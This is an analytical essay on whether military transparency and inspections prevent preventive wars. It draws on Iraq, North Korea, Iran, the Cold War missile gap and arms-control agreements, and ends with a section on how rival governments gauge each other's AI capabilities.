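Iraq's reactors were under international safeguards when Israel bombed them in 1981. According to the book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on recordings and documents captured in Iraq, Saddam Hussein responded by giving the nuclear programme more resources and hiding it. His scientists avoided buying sensitive equipment abroad because suppliers might have alerted intelligence agencies. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared the agency in those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold". Israel learned of the secret enrichment effort only in 1989, and the United States discovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

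After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and linked the lifting of sanctions to its cooperation with inspectors. Saddam at first wanted to resume the nuclear work, but the threat of renewed war changed his mind. He ordered his stocks destroyed in secret and had his officials cover up the evidence. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration to write only about activities "that are known already". The secret destruction would have made Iraq's false declaration true after the fact, and its leaders expected a short inspection followed by the end of sanctions.

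Iraq's concealment plan failed in 1995, when Kamil defected to Jordan. Fearing that he had told everything, Iraq made extensive new admissions. They were largely true, but each one showed that an earlier declaration had been false, so Iraq looked less trustworthy the more it disclosed.

In the late 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors' visits to palaces and security sites. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Iraq's fear that the inspectors would help the CIA overthrow Saddam. In 1998 Iraq ended its cooperation, the inspectors left, and American and British aircraft bombed suspected weapons sites for four days in Operation Desert Fox. UN weapons inspectors did not return for four years.

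By the autumn of 2002 the United States was openly preparing to invade. Saddam let the inspectors back in that November, and in December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages in which it denied having banned weapons. American officials dismissed it as another lie. The inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections and found no active programme. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council there was no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for other weapons, said that resolving the remaining questions would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

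The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the country more freely than any inspectors before it. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq's declaration of December 2002 had therefore been right on the main point, but the group also concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended.

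### Why Iraq could not prove that it had no weapons

A state can prove that it has a weapon by showing one, but to prove that it has none, it must show that nothing is hidden anywhere. The less likely inspectors are to find a hidden weapon, the less convincing it is when they find nothing.

Suppose an official is 90% sure that a state has hidden weapons, and that inspectors would have a 60% chance of finding them if they existed. If the inspectors find nothing, the official should still be 78% sure. An official who began at 50% should drop to 29%. To bring the first official below 10%, the inspectors would need about a 99% chance of finding any hidden weapons. An official who thinks the state can hide its weapons perfectly would have no reason to change their estimate. A failed search is evidence of absence if inspectors had some chance of finding weapons, and by March 2003 inspectors in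 Iraq had a fairly good chance, though Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, often repeated that the absence of evidence was not evidence of absence.

Iraq had made the task harder by destroying the evidence along with the weapons. It had admitted producing about 8,500 litres of anthrax and said it had secretly destroyed all of it in 1991. Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had given no convincing evidence of this. Iraqi officials had few documents to show him, and in the final weeks before the invasion they were digging up old bomb fragments and proposing soil tests to estimate how much anthrax they had poured away.

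Even honest attempts to comply could look like concealment. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell played the Security Council an intercepted conversation in which an Iraqi officer ordered another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. American researchers who later studied Iraqi records concluded that the officers were clearing away remnants of old programmes so that inspectors would find nothing suspicious.

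In 1993 South Africa announced that it had built six nuclear weapons and taken them apart. IAEA inspectors compared its production records with the uranium it still held, and the world accepted that no weapons remained. In January 2003 Condoleezza Rice, President Bush's national security adviser, cited South Africa as an example of real disarmament. But South Africa had kept its records, its government was giving up power, and no other state was looking for a reason to attack it. Iraq might have won more trust by keeping full records in 1991, but it would still have faced an American government that wanted to remove Saddam.

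### Why Saddam Hussein did not come clean

*Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that Iraqi leaders feared punishment if they admitted how much they had hidden. They thought new admissions would anger the United States and make it harder for sympathetic members of the Security Council to defend Iraq. The paper finds no new evidence in the Iraqi records for the explanation that became common after the invasion, that Saddam wanted Iran, Israel and his own people to suspect he still had banned weapons. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up his missiles and other weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In this account, the commitment problem was on the American side, because the United States could not convincingly promise to lift sanctions if Iraq complied. By 1998 it had made clear that it wanted Saddam removed and would keep the sanctions as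 long as he ruled.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer adds an explanation from inside the Iraqi state, which she calls the "cheater's dilemma". Officials were afraid to disclose embarrassing facts, even with permission, because Saddam might turn on them. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts this but objects that it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much, since the outside powers failed to recognise openness when they eventually got it.

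None of this explains why Saddam ran such a risk after losing badly to the United States in 1991. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, argues that he thought the risk was small. Desert Fox had taught him that the United States would respond to obstruction with bombing, which he could survive. In Schram's model, a rising state decides how far to push, and its rival can accept this, go to war, or "hassle" it with limited attacks that slow its rise. The rising state does not know how good its rival is at hassling. In one numerical example, the rival has a 20% chance of being the type that is worse at it. The rising state at first plays safe, and war never happens. When the rival's ability to hassle improves, most of all for the type that was already better at it, the rising state pushes further because it will probably face only limited attacks. The chance of war rises from zero to 20%.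 For Iraq, pushing further meant keeping inspectors out, which protected its military secrets but made it look like a rising power.

After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he could have absorbed another American strike and was more worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses. As Schram quotes it, this fits Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, with Iran as the enemy who might learn too much, better than it fits the common reading that Saddam was confessing to a bluff about his weapons. Saddam had reasons to lie to his captors, but Schram also cites a recorded discussion in which an adviser told him that the Americans preferred air strikes to sending troops.

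Schram's theory best fits the years from 1998 to 2002. It also explains why Saddam let the inspectors back once an invasion looked likely, but not why the invasion went ahead anyway. Debs and Monteiro treat Iraq as a mistaken preventive war caused by imperfect information, but better information arrived in the last months before the war and made little difference in Washington. Historians still dispute the reasons for the invasion. Melvyn Leffler emphasises genuine fear of another attack after September 2001, while the political scientist Ahsan Butt argues that the administration wanted to demonstrate American power. Full disclosure much earlier might have helped Iraq if Leffler is right, but no disclosure could have saved it if Butt is.

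### North Korea's claim to have the bomb

While Iraq was denying that it had banned weapons, North Korea was moving towards claiming nuclear ones. It expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. In April 2003, weeks after the invasion of Iraq, a North Korean diplomat told the American envoy James Kelly at talks in Beijing that his country had nuclear weapons. The press reported the claim almost at once. North Korea did not declare the weapons publicly until February 2005 and first tested one in October 2006.

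American officials had only partial evidence. They could watch the reactor at Yongbyon by satellite, and the CIA had estimated since the 1990s that North Korea might have one or two bombs. Some officials thought North Korea's claim was a bargaining move. In January 2004 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a glass jar of what he judged to be plutonium. He reported seeing no proof that North Korea could turn it into a bomb. The United States chose talks, which began in August 2003 and also included China, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

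Announcing that it had the bomb may have helped North Korea escape Iraq's fate, but the country was already dangerous to attack. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, when North Korea claimed no weapons, and the expected destruction from a new Korean war was a large part of the case against a strike. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. In 2003 the United States was also busy in Iraq, and China did not want North Korea to collapse. The case fits Debs and Monteiro's argument that a state can get the bomb only if something else already protects it. North Korea's own government put more weight on weapons, declaring in April 2003 that Iraq had shown that disarming through inspections invites war.

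Analysts disagree about why North Korea made the claim. Some think it had decided long before to keep its weapons and that the invasion of Iraq only confirmed that decision. Others think it would have traded them for security guarantees and aid, in which case the disclosure was meant to start negotiations.

### Iran and the attacks of June 2025

Iran is the hardest case for the view that inspections prevent wars. Inspectors were visiting Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iraq was also under intensive inspection when the United States invaded, but inspectors had been back there for less than four months, while the IAEA had been inspecting Iran for decades.

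On 31 May 2025 the IAEA reported that three undeclared sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stresses that the same report found "no credible indications" of such a programme continuing. On 9 June the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had tried to clean up the old sites and had accumulated more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). He could not give an assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. On 12 June the IAEA's board adopted a resolution that set out the findings on undeclared material and noted Iran's lack of credible answers.

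Iran and Israel read these findings in opposite ways. The *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, took the absence of evidence of diversion to military purposes as confirmation that the programme was peaceful. Israel attacked on 13 June. Its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, justified the attack in a letter circulated at the UN as *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2025). The letter cited the board's finding that Iran was in breach of its obligations, along with Israeli intelligence that Iran was secretly speeding up work on a weapon. It called the attack the "last window of opportunity" and did not mention that the inspectors had no credible indications of an ongoing secret programme.

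Grossi kept making the distinction during the fighting. He told Fox News that Iran had enough material for several warheads, but that this should not be equated with having a nuclear weapon (Owen and Tobin, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says Iran has material to build bombs*). He said on CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one (*IAEA Chief Admits No Evidence of Iranian Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). Two days after the Fox News report, the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Its letter to the Security Council gave "eliminating Iran's nuclear programme" as the purpose and invoked collective self-defence (US Mission to the UN, 2025, *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*).

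The inspectors' reports gave solid support to the claim that Iran could soon build a bomb, but much weaker support to the claim that it would not. This is the commitment problem again, since measuring the uranium could not show what Iran would do with it later. The timing also fits Bas and Coe's theory, in which a rival waits and attacks when the bomb seems close. The threat of attack did not deter Iran from openly enriching uranium, perhaps because its leaders thought that stopping short of a weapon would keep them safe.

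The reports probably did not cause the attack. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on the day it began that he had ordered preparations in November 2024. By then Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on its border, and had damaged Iran's air defences, which made an attack much less risky. The board's resolution probably did more to justify the war than to start it. Whether the war was mistaken depends on whether Iran was secretly working on a weapon. Israel said it was, but the inspectors had not seen such work.

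The attacks made Iran's nuclear programme much harder to monitor. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the bombing began that day and that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. In October 2025 Grossi told Rudaw that he could say Iran had no weapons programme "because we have been inspecting", and that without inspections doubts would grow.

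The doubts grew, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. An interim deal in June seemed to make inspections possible. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that Grossi expected visits to the enrichment sites, while Iran said they would have to wait for a final deal. Fighting resumed in July, and in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

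By mid-November the agency had still not seen the bombed sites. It has concluded that it cannot rule out the diversion of nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). It has lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. If Iran enriched this further, it could be enough for up to ten weapons (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). Grossi has said that the agency has seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities since June 2025, but satellites cannot show what is in the tunnels. At the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

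Iran's reasons for refusing inspections resemble those that Coe and Vaynman found in Iraq. A deputy foreign minister told an interviewer that the agency probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked. The United States has offered a $20 million reward for information on Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complains that this could turn inspectors into spies. Iran's nuclear chief said in late November that his country had built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

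Iraq and Iran both became more secretive after attacks on sites that inspectors were monitoring, Iraq after 1981 and Iran after 2025. The attackers then had to guess at the programmes they had tried to stop, and frightened governments tend to overestimate the threat. This may not happen every time, as Syria does not appear to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

### Why the famous cases cannot give a rate

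The historical record may undercount the cases in which openness prevented an attack, because historians write about crises and successful openness may not produce one. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state does not arm if its rival can clearly see what it is doing, so the rival has no reason to debate a preventive attack. Such cases leave little trace in the archives, and lists of wars that almost happened omit them.

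Suppose there were 200 rising states, 150 open about their capabilities and 50 secretive. If rivals attacked three of the open states and five of the secretive ones, the risk of attack was 2% for open states and 10% for secretive ones. A historian who studied only the eight attacks would find that three of the victims had been open, and might conclude that openness offered little protection. The historian would also need to count the 192 states that were not attacked to see that secretive states were attacked at five times the rate of open ones.

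Even with all 200 cases, it would be hard to know whether openness made states safer, because states with nothing to hide or no dangerous enemies find it easy to be open. Argentina and Brazil both ran secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. Their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint inspection agency. Neither fought a preventive war, but they had been drawing closer for years and neither was likely to attack the other. Their openness may have been as much a result of better relations as a cause.

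Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps tried to widen the sample by collecting cases in which states attacked nuclear programmes or seriously considered it, including near misses such as China in 1964. They found that attacks were more likely when the two states had fought before and when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. Their sample still leaves out programmes that governments never started because others would have noticed, which are the cases where openness would have done the most good.

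The surviving records are uneven too. Scholars can read what Saddam told his advisers because the United States invaded Iraq and took the tapes. They know far less about North Korean or Iranian decisions, and they have learned about the American debate over China mostly from files declassified decades later.

The five crises also differ in how dangerous the rival was to fight. The United States held back from attacking China and North Korea, which would have been dangerous to fight. It attacked Iraq, which was weak, and joined Israel in attacking Iran after Iran's defences and allies had suffered heavy losses. In these four cases, how damaging a war was expected to be matches the decision to attack or hold back better than openness does. Germany in 1914 is the exception, because its leaders went to war with strong enemies they expected to become even stronger.

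## Do military disclosures change what rivals believe?

In laboratory experiments, researchers can control what each player knows and count every pair of players, including the pairs that settle quietly. Historians can do neither, but they can sometimes read what leaders said when a rival revealed something. Both kinds of study should distinguish whether a rival believes a disclosure, whether it then feels safer, and whether it starts arming faster.

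### Experiments with hidden strength

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) used laboratory games to measure separately how private information and the commitment problem affect the risk of conflict, which is hard to do with historical records. The commitment problem sharply raised the rate of conflict. When power was going to shift, private information made no significant difference to that rate. A full and trusted disclosure would remove private information, so this is close to a direct test of whether disclosure helps when one side is rising.

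But "no significant difference" means only that Quek could not distinguish an effect from chance. Suppose hidden information raises the rate of conflict from 40% to 50%. An experiment with 50 pairs in each condition would detect this only about one time in six. Ignorance about the present can also increase conflict less when fear of the future has already made it common.

Private information does seem to matter when neither side is growing stronger. In 1991 Robert Forsythe, John Kennan and Barry Sopher published an experiment on strikes in which only one of two bargainers knew how much money there was to divide. Costly breakdowns were more common in the games where theory predicted them. Dustin Tingley's 2011 experiment supports the other half of Quek's result. Players divided money repeatedly while their bargaining strength changed, and they wasted more of it when the game was more likely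 to continue, because they had more to lose if the other side broke its promise.

To see whether the laboratory result was realistic, Quek also studied Japan's decision to go to war in 1941. In July 1940 the US Congress had voted to expand the navy by about 70%. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet was about 70% as strong as the American fleet in late 1941 and would be only about 30% as strong by 1944. An American oil embargo was also draining their fuel reserves. Japan could learn about the shipbuilding from public sources, because Congress had passed the law openly. The Americans underrated Japanese pilots and torpedoes, but correcting that mistake would not have slowed American shipbuilding.

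Players in laboratory games risk only small sums of money, so some researchers have studied politicians instead. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon ran a survey experiment with current and former members of the Israeli parliament. Public threats and military mobilisation both made the politicians think that a foreign country was more determined to fight. The size of the effect depended on the politicians' general outlook on foreign policy, rather than on their military or political experience.

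Signals meant to reassure may work less well. Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Rathbun ran survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal drove opinions further apart. If officials react the same way, a rising state will find it hardest to reassure the people who are pressing for an attack. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that whether others believe a promise of restraint depends on the promiser's power and its reputation for restraint. A state that proves its strength makes its threats more believable but does not improve that reputation.

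### The missile gap

In October 1961 the United States publicly told the Soviet Union that it knew American forces were stronger, and historians can now read some of what Soviet leaders said about the announcement.

In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in long-range missiles. It successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, two months later. Khrushchev boasted that his country was making missiles like sausages. In JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a forum transcript, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled that in 1957 the United States estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 intercontinental missiles by 1961. A government commission warned that it might then be able to destroy most American forces in a surprise attack. By 1961 the Soviet Union had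 four intercontinental missiles.

Khrushchev was bluffing because he was weak. The Soviet air force had already fooled Western observers at an air show in 1955 by flying the same bombers past them several times. According to the historian Timothy Naftali, Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to cut conventional forces and wait for better missiles, and he feared that the Americans would take advantage if they found out. An American army officer with access to the intelligence estimates was spying for him, so he could check whether the deception was working.

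The Americans believed Khrushchev's bluffs and armed faster. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Naftali thinks that Khrushchev's bluffing worsened the imbalance he was trying to hide. The bluffing also encouraged the United States to prepare for an attack he did not intend to make.

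President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but he could not explain why without revealing the U-2 spy plane and later the Corona satellites. When the photographs showed very few Soviet missiles, CIA analysts hesitated to accept the count. Kaplan explains that almost everyone in American intelligence assumed the Soviet Union was preparing for a first strike, and a few dozen missiles were too few for one. Analysts had to reconsider their view of Soviet intentions to believe the count.

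The type of evidence also mattered. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing, but an agent might be lying or working for the other side. Photographs were harder to dismiss. Even so, Air Force officers showed slides of a medieval tower in Siberia and suggested it might contain a missile.

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 the new Kennedy administration had concluded that the missile gap was in America's favour. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, mentioned this informally to reporters, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that the Soviets were ahead.

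During that year's crisis over Berlin, the administration made the point more formally in a speech Gilpatric gave to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October. Kennedy and the State Department had both approved it. Time called it the administration's sternest warning yet to Russia. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, Gilpatric listed six hundred strategic bombers, six Polaris submarines and dozens of intercontinental missiles. He said that the US forces that survived a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as destructive as everything the Soviet Union could launch in a first strike. He meant to deter an attack, but the claim was also alarming in Moscow, because a force that could do this much damage after being hit could do much more if it struck first.

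Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. He learned from the speech that the Americans knew too and were willing to say so, so he could no longer press his demands over Berlin as though he were ahead. Naftali cites Soviet records released in the early 2000s, in which Khrushchev told his colleagues that war was now possible and that the Americans would use weapons to frighten others into concessions, as the Soviet Union had been doing. The disclosure changed his beliefs as Washington intended, but it made him feel less safe.

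America's allies took the speech better. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric said that the administration had also wanted to persuade NATO governments to strengthen their conventional forces. He could vouch only for the speech's effect on those governments. When he visited the British, Italian and West German defence ministers soon afterwards, he found the talks easier because he could use the published figures.

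#### Did the speech contribute to the missiles in Cuba?

Naftali thinks Khrushchev still wanted to deter the United States but could no longer do so by bluffing, so he put pressure on it all over the world in 1962, which led to the Cuban missile crisis.

Khrushchev had other reasons to send missiles to Cuba. The United States had backed a failed invasion of the island in April 1961, and he expected another attempt. American nuclear missiles stood in Turkey, and the dispute over Berlin remained unsettled. In his memoirs he stressed the defence of Cuba but added that the missiles would have evened the balance of power. The Soviet Union had many medium-range missiles, which could reach American cities only from somewhere like Cuba. Khrushchev knew about the imbalance before Gilpatric's speech, and he decided to send the missiles in May 1962, seven months after it. The speech may well have made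 the problem more urgent, but it probably did not create it.

The United States could have told Khrushchev privately that it knew how weak he was. Kennedy and his brother Robert had a back channel to him, but Naftali found no sign that anyone in the administration suggested using it for this. At the JFK Library forum, the historian John Prados thought that a private approach might have worked, though he doubted that Kennedy was ready for arms control before the Cuban crisis. Naftali disagreed about Kennedy but could not say whether a private message would have calmed Khrushchev. It would have spared him the humiliation, but his entire security policy assumed that the Americans would not find out about his weakness.

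#### What the Americans did with the truth

By 1961 American leaders knew they were ahead and had reason to expect their lead to shrink, which gave them a motive for preventive war. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 meeting where military and intelligence chiefs presented Kennedy with plans for a surprise nuclear attack. Some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently thought American missile superiority in late 1963 might be enough for a successful first strike. The briefing came from a group that studied nuclear war every year, so it does not show that anyone was about to recommend an attack. In September, at the height of the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen also studied a limited first strike. Kennedy ordered neither attack, but Khrushchev had some reason to fear what the Americans might do once they knew he was weak.

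The truth about Soviet missile numbers reduced American fear of a surprise attack. Naftali says that the administration began to worry more about subversion in poorer countries and put more effort into counterinsurgency and conventional forces. But it kept building missiles. Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force at first wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles and later asked for 2,000. The administration settled on 1,000, although it knew that the Soviet Union had very few.

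Kennedy asked McNamara why the United States needed so many missiles. According to Naftali, the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk a Soviet crash programme that might leave the United States behind in four years' time. Satellites could count existing missiles but could not rule out such a programme. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in number of missiles around 1970. Some blame the American build-up, while others, as Kaplan notes, think the Soviet Union would have done the same anyway.

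### Weapons revealed for effect

Gilpatric could rely on numbers that the Soviet Union had other ways to check, but a government with a new kind of weapon may have to demonstrate it. Montgomery (2019), in *Signals of strength*, argues that because military strength is hard to gauge, states sometimes need demonstrations to deter enemies and reassure allies. Earlier scholars mostly assumed that states hid their capabilities, showed them off for prestige, or used displays to communicate resolve. In an anti-satellite test in March 2019, India destroyed one of its own satellites and so proved that it could hit one, which an announcement could not have done. New technologies may be harder to demonstrate convincingly, since nobody yet knows how they will perform in battle.

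Formal models in a study reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024) show how revealing a weapon in a crisis can make a rival revise its estimate of the owner's strength. The study and Montgomery's argument explain how a rival might react. Mahnken's Cold War cases offer evidence of how the Soviet Union did react, although he is less interested in reassuring a rival than in making it spend money badly.

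The United States developed the B-1 bomber openly. It was designed to fly low under Soviet radar, and American strategists expected it to push the Soviet Union into spending more on air defence, which already took about 15% of its military budget. Earlier American plans for fast, high-flying aircraft had led the Soviet Union to build the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft, and both Soviet weapons were poorly suited to the low-flying bombers it used instead. In these cases, Soviet planners took American programmes seriously enough to pay for defences before they knew whether the aircraft would ever fly.

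Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said in 1987 that American bombers had forced the Soviet Union to spend the equivalent of more than $120 billion on air defence. He made this claim in a report to Congress, which funded the bombers, and it is unclear how much the Soviet Union would have spent without them.

Mahnken reports that the Soviet air-defence budget rose by 8% a year after the United States deployed the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1983. But the Pentagon did not acknowledge the aircraft until November 1988. Until then, Soviet planners were reacting to press reports, espionage and a short announcement in 1980 that the United States was developing stealth, and they may also have been responding to other weapons. The increase suggests that the Soviet Union armed against a threat it only partly understood, but it is weak evidence of what a fuller disclosure would have done.

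Some of these disclosures were aimed at domestic audiences, not Moscow. The Carter administration announced the stealth programme in 1980, during an election campaign, partly to deflect criticism for cancelling the B-1. The Air Force published the cost of the B-2 stealth bomber in 1986 because members of Congress suspected that the Pentagon was using secrecy to avoid scrutiny. Soviet intelligence had to work out how much of each announcement was domestic politics.

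The United States also tried to exaggerate a capability. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the army tried four times in 1983 and 1984 to hit a missile warhead with an interceptor. The directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit, but the first three interceptors missed by too much. For the fourth test they dropped this plan but illuminated the target so that the interceptor's sensors could find it more easily, and officials announced a success. The Pentagon ended the deception programme partly because it would lose more by being caught than it could gain.

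Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously. Within days of President Reagan announcing his programme in March 1983, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov accused the United States of trying to disarm the Soviet Union in the face of American nuclear weapons. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Soviet leaders treated Reagan's plans as "a real threat". But he was describing their reaction to the programme announced more than a year before the successful test, so his words are not evidence that the test fooled anyone.

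Fear did not lead the Soviet Union to match the programme. Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet documents on the programme, found that the Soviet Union quickly identified ways to avoid a race in missile defence and concentrated on advanced missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could defeat such defences. Levy lists the ability to rearm as one factor that makes a preventive attack less tempting, and the Soviet Union still had that ability in the 1980s. A rival that responds to a disclosure by arming may therefore be choosing an alternative to war.

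### Openness by agreement

In each of these cases one government chose what to reveal and when, but states can also agree in advance to be open. In the 1986 Stockholm agreement, 35 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, promised to give at least 42 days' notice of exercises involving 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. They also agreed to invite foreign observers to larger exercises, publish a yearly calendar, and accept up to three short-notice inspections a year that they could not refuse. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk under the agreement.

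The agreement dealt mainly with the fear of surprise attack. Exercises are good cover for one, as in 1968, when Soviet-led exercises in Czechoslovakia took place shortly before the invasion. If a neighbour can see that an exercise is routine, it has less reason to strike first. This reduces the danger of pre-emptive attack more than that of preventive war, because notice of next month's manoeuvres does not show who will be stronger in ten years.

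It is hard to tell whether the agreement made governments feel safer, because so much else changed at the same time. In 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all intermediate-range missiles, and the next year he announced a cut of 500,000 troops. Andrew Kydd, who has studied the end of the Cold War as a problem of trust, credits sacrifices like these with persuading the West that Soviet aims had changed. The cuts weakened the Soviet Union's ability to attack, which notices and inspections alone did not do. In 1996 the analyst Marie-France Desjardins warned that enthusiasts were overselling confidence-building measures, as agreements like the one at Stockholm are known.

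Dan Lindley reached a similarly modest conclusion in a study of how information from peacekeepers and diplomatic forums affected rivals. The information sometimes helped, for instance by countering rumours, but did less where each side already had good intelligence. In the Concert of Europe, the system of great-power meetings after the Napoleonic Wars, greater openness sometimes worsened disputes by making hostile intentions clear.

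In 1955 Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other photograph their territory from the air. Khrushchev rejected this as spying. He had good reason to, since the photographs would have exposed the weakness he spent the next six years hiding. A similar treaty took effect in 2002 and came to include 34 countries. They flew more than 1,500 unarmed observation flights over one another and shared the pictures.

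The Americans and Russians already had satellites, so the Open Skies flights were most useful to members without them. Governments could also discuss the shared pictures openly without exposing a secret source, avoiding the difficulty Eisenhower had faced during the missile gap. But the flights could not improve relations between governments that distrusted each other for other reasons. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights and left the treaty in 2020, and Russia left the following year.

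In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering near Ukraine's border. Russia did not answer. By then, commercial satellite images had made the build-up public, and the American and British governments were openly warning of an invasion. Few governments disputed the number of troops, but French and German officials still doubted that Russia would use them for a full-scale invasion.

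## What do rival governments learn from public displays of AI capability?

In early 2022, commercial satellite images let anyone count the Russian troops near Ukraine. Satellites can also photograph a rival's data centres, but those images are a much poorer guide to its strength than images of its tank regiments.

### What outsiders can see

Developers train and run large AI models on many thousands of specialised chips, which need big buildings, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that an outsider can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images and other open sources. Export rules also help a little with such estimates. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so American officials know roughly what China can buy legally, though not what smugglers bring in.

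Rival governments can learn more from released models. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a foreign government can download a model and test it in its own laboratory. The leading American companies usually keep the weights of their best models private and let customers use the models over the internet. One of these companies, Anthropic, does not offer its Claude models in China, but according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Chinese programmers are fans of its coding tool.

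Developers can also copy some of a stronger model's ability after its release by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill American models, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

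Developers also publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and many write safety reports about the dangerous things a new model did in their own tests. These sources cover only the models that a company has chosen to reveal. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja pokonała matematyków. USA tracą przewagę*, Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model just 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular leaderboard in March 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that it would not release it to the public. The leaderboard had not included this model, so it had understated American strength.

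### What outsiders cannot see

Two data centres with the same chips can produce very different models. If one developer's training methods are twice as efficient, 50,000 of its chips do the work of 100,000 elsewhere, and satellites cannot detect the difference. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* expects rivals' capabilities to become harder to estimate as developers keep their best models in-house for longer. It adds that a state with a few spies inside its rival's leading project would still know a good deal, so some governments may know about models that the public does not.

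Rival governments find it even harder to judge how far a capability has been turned into military power. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its procurement notices. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens in six months for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These are a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices the procurement platform carries each day, and they record only what the PLA wants. In November 2024 the PLA advertised for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone supplied them, according to Taipei Times (2025).

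A government may arm in response to capabilities that a rival only wants. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises Washington to respond to Chinese interest in AI-enabled surveillance by investing in deception and counter-sensing. It also warns that the Chinese military wants AI systems that process huge amounts of open-source data to inform strategic decisions. Americans who send military signals may therefore have to consider how an AI system will interpret them.

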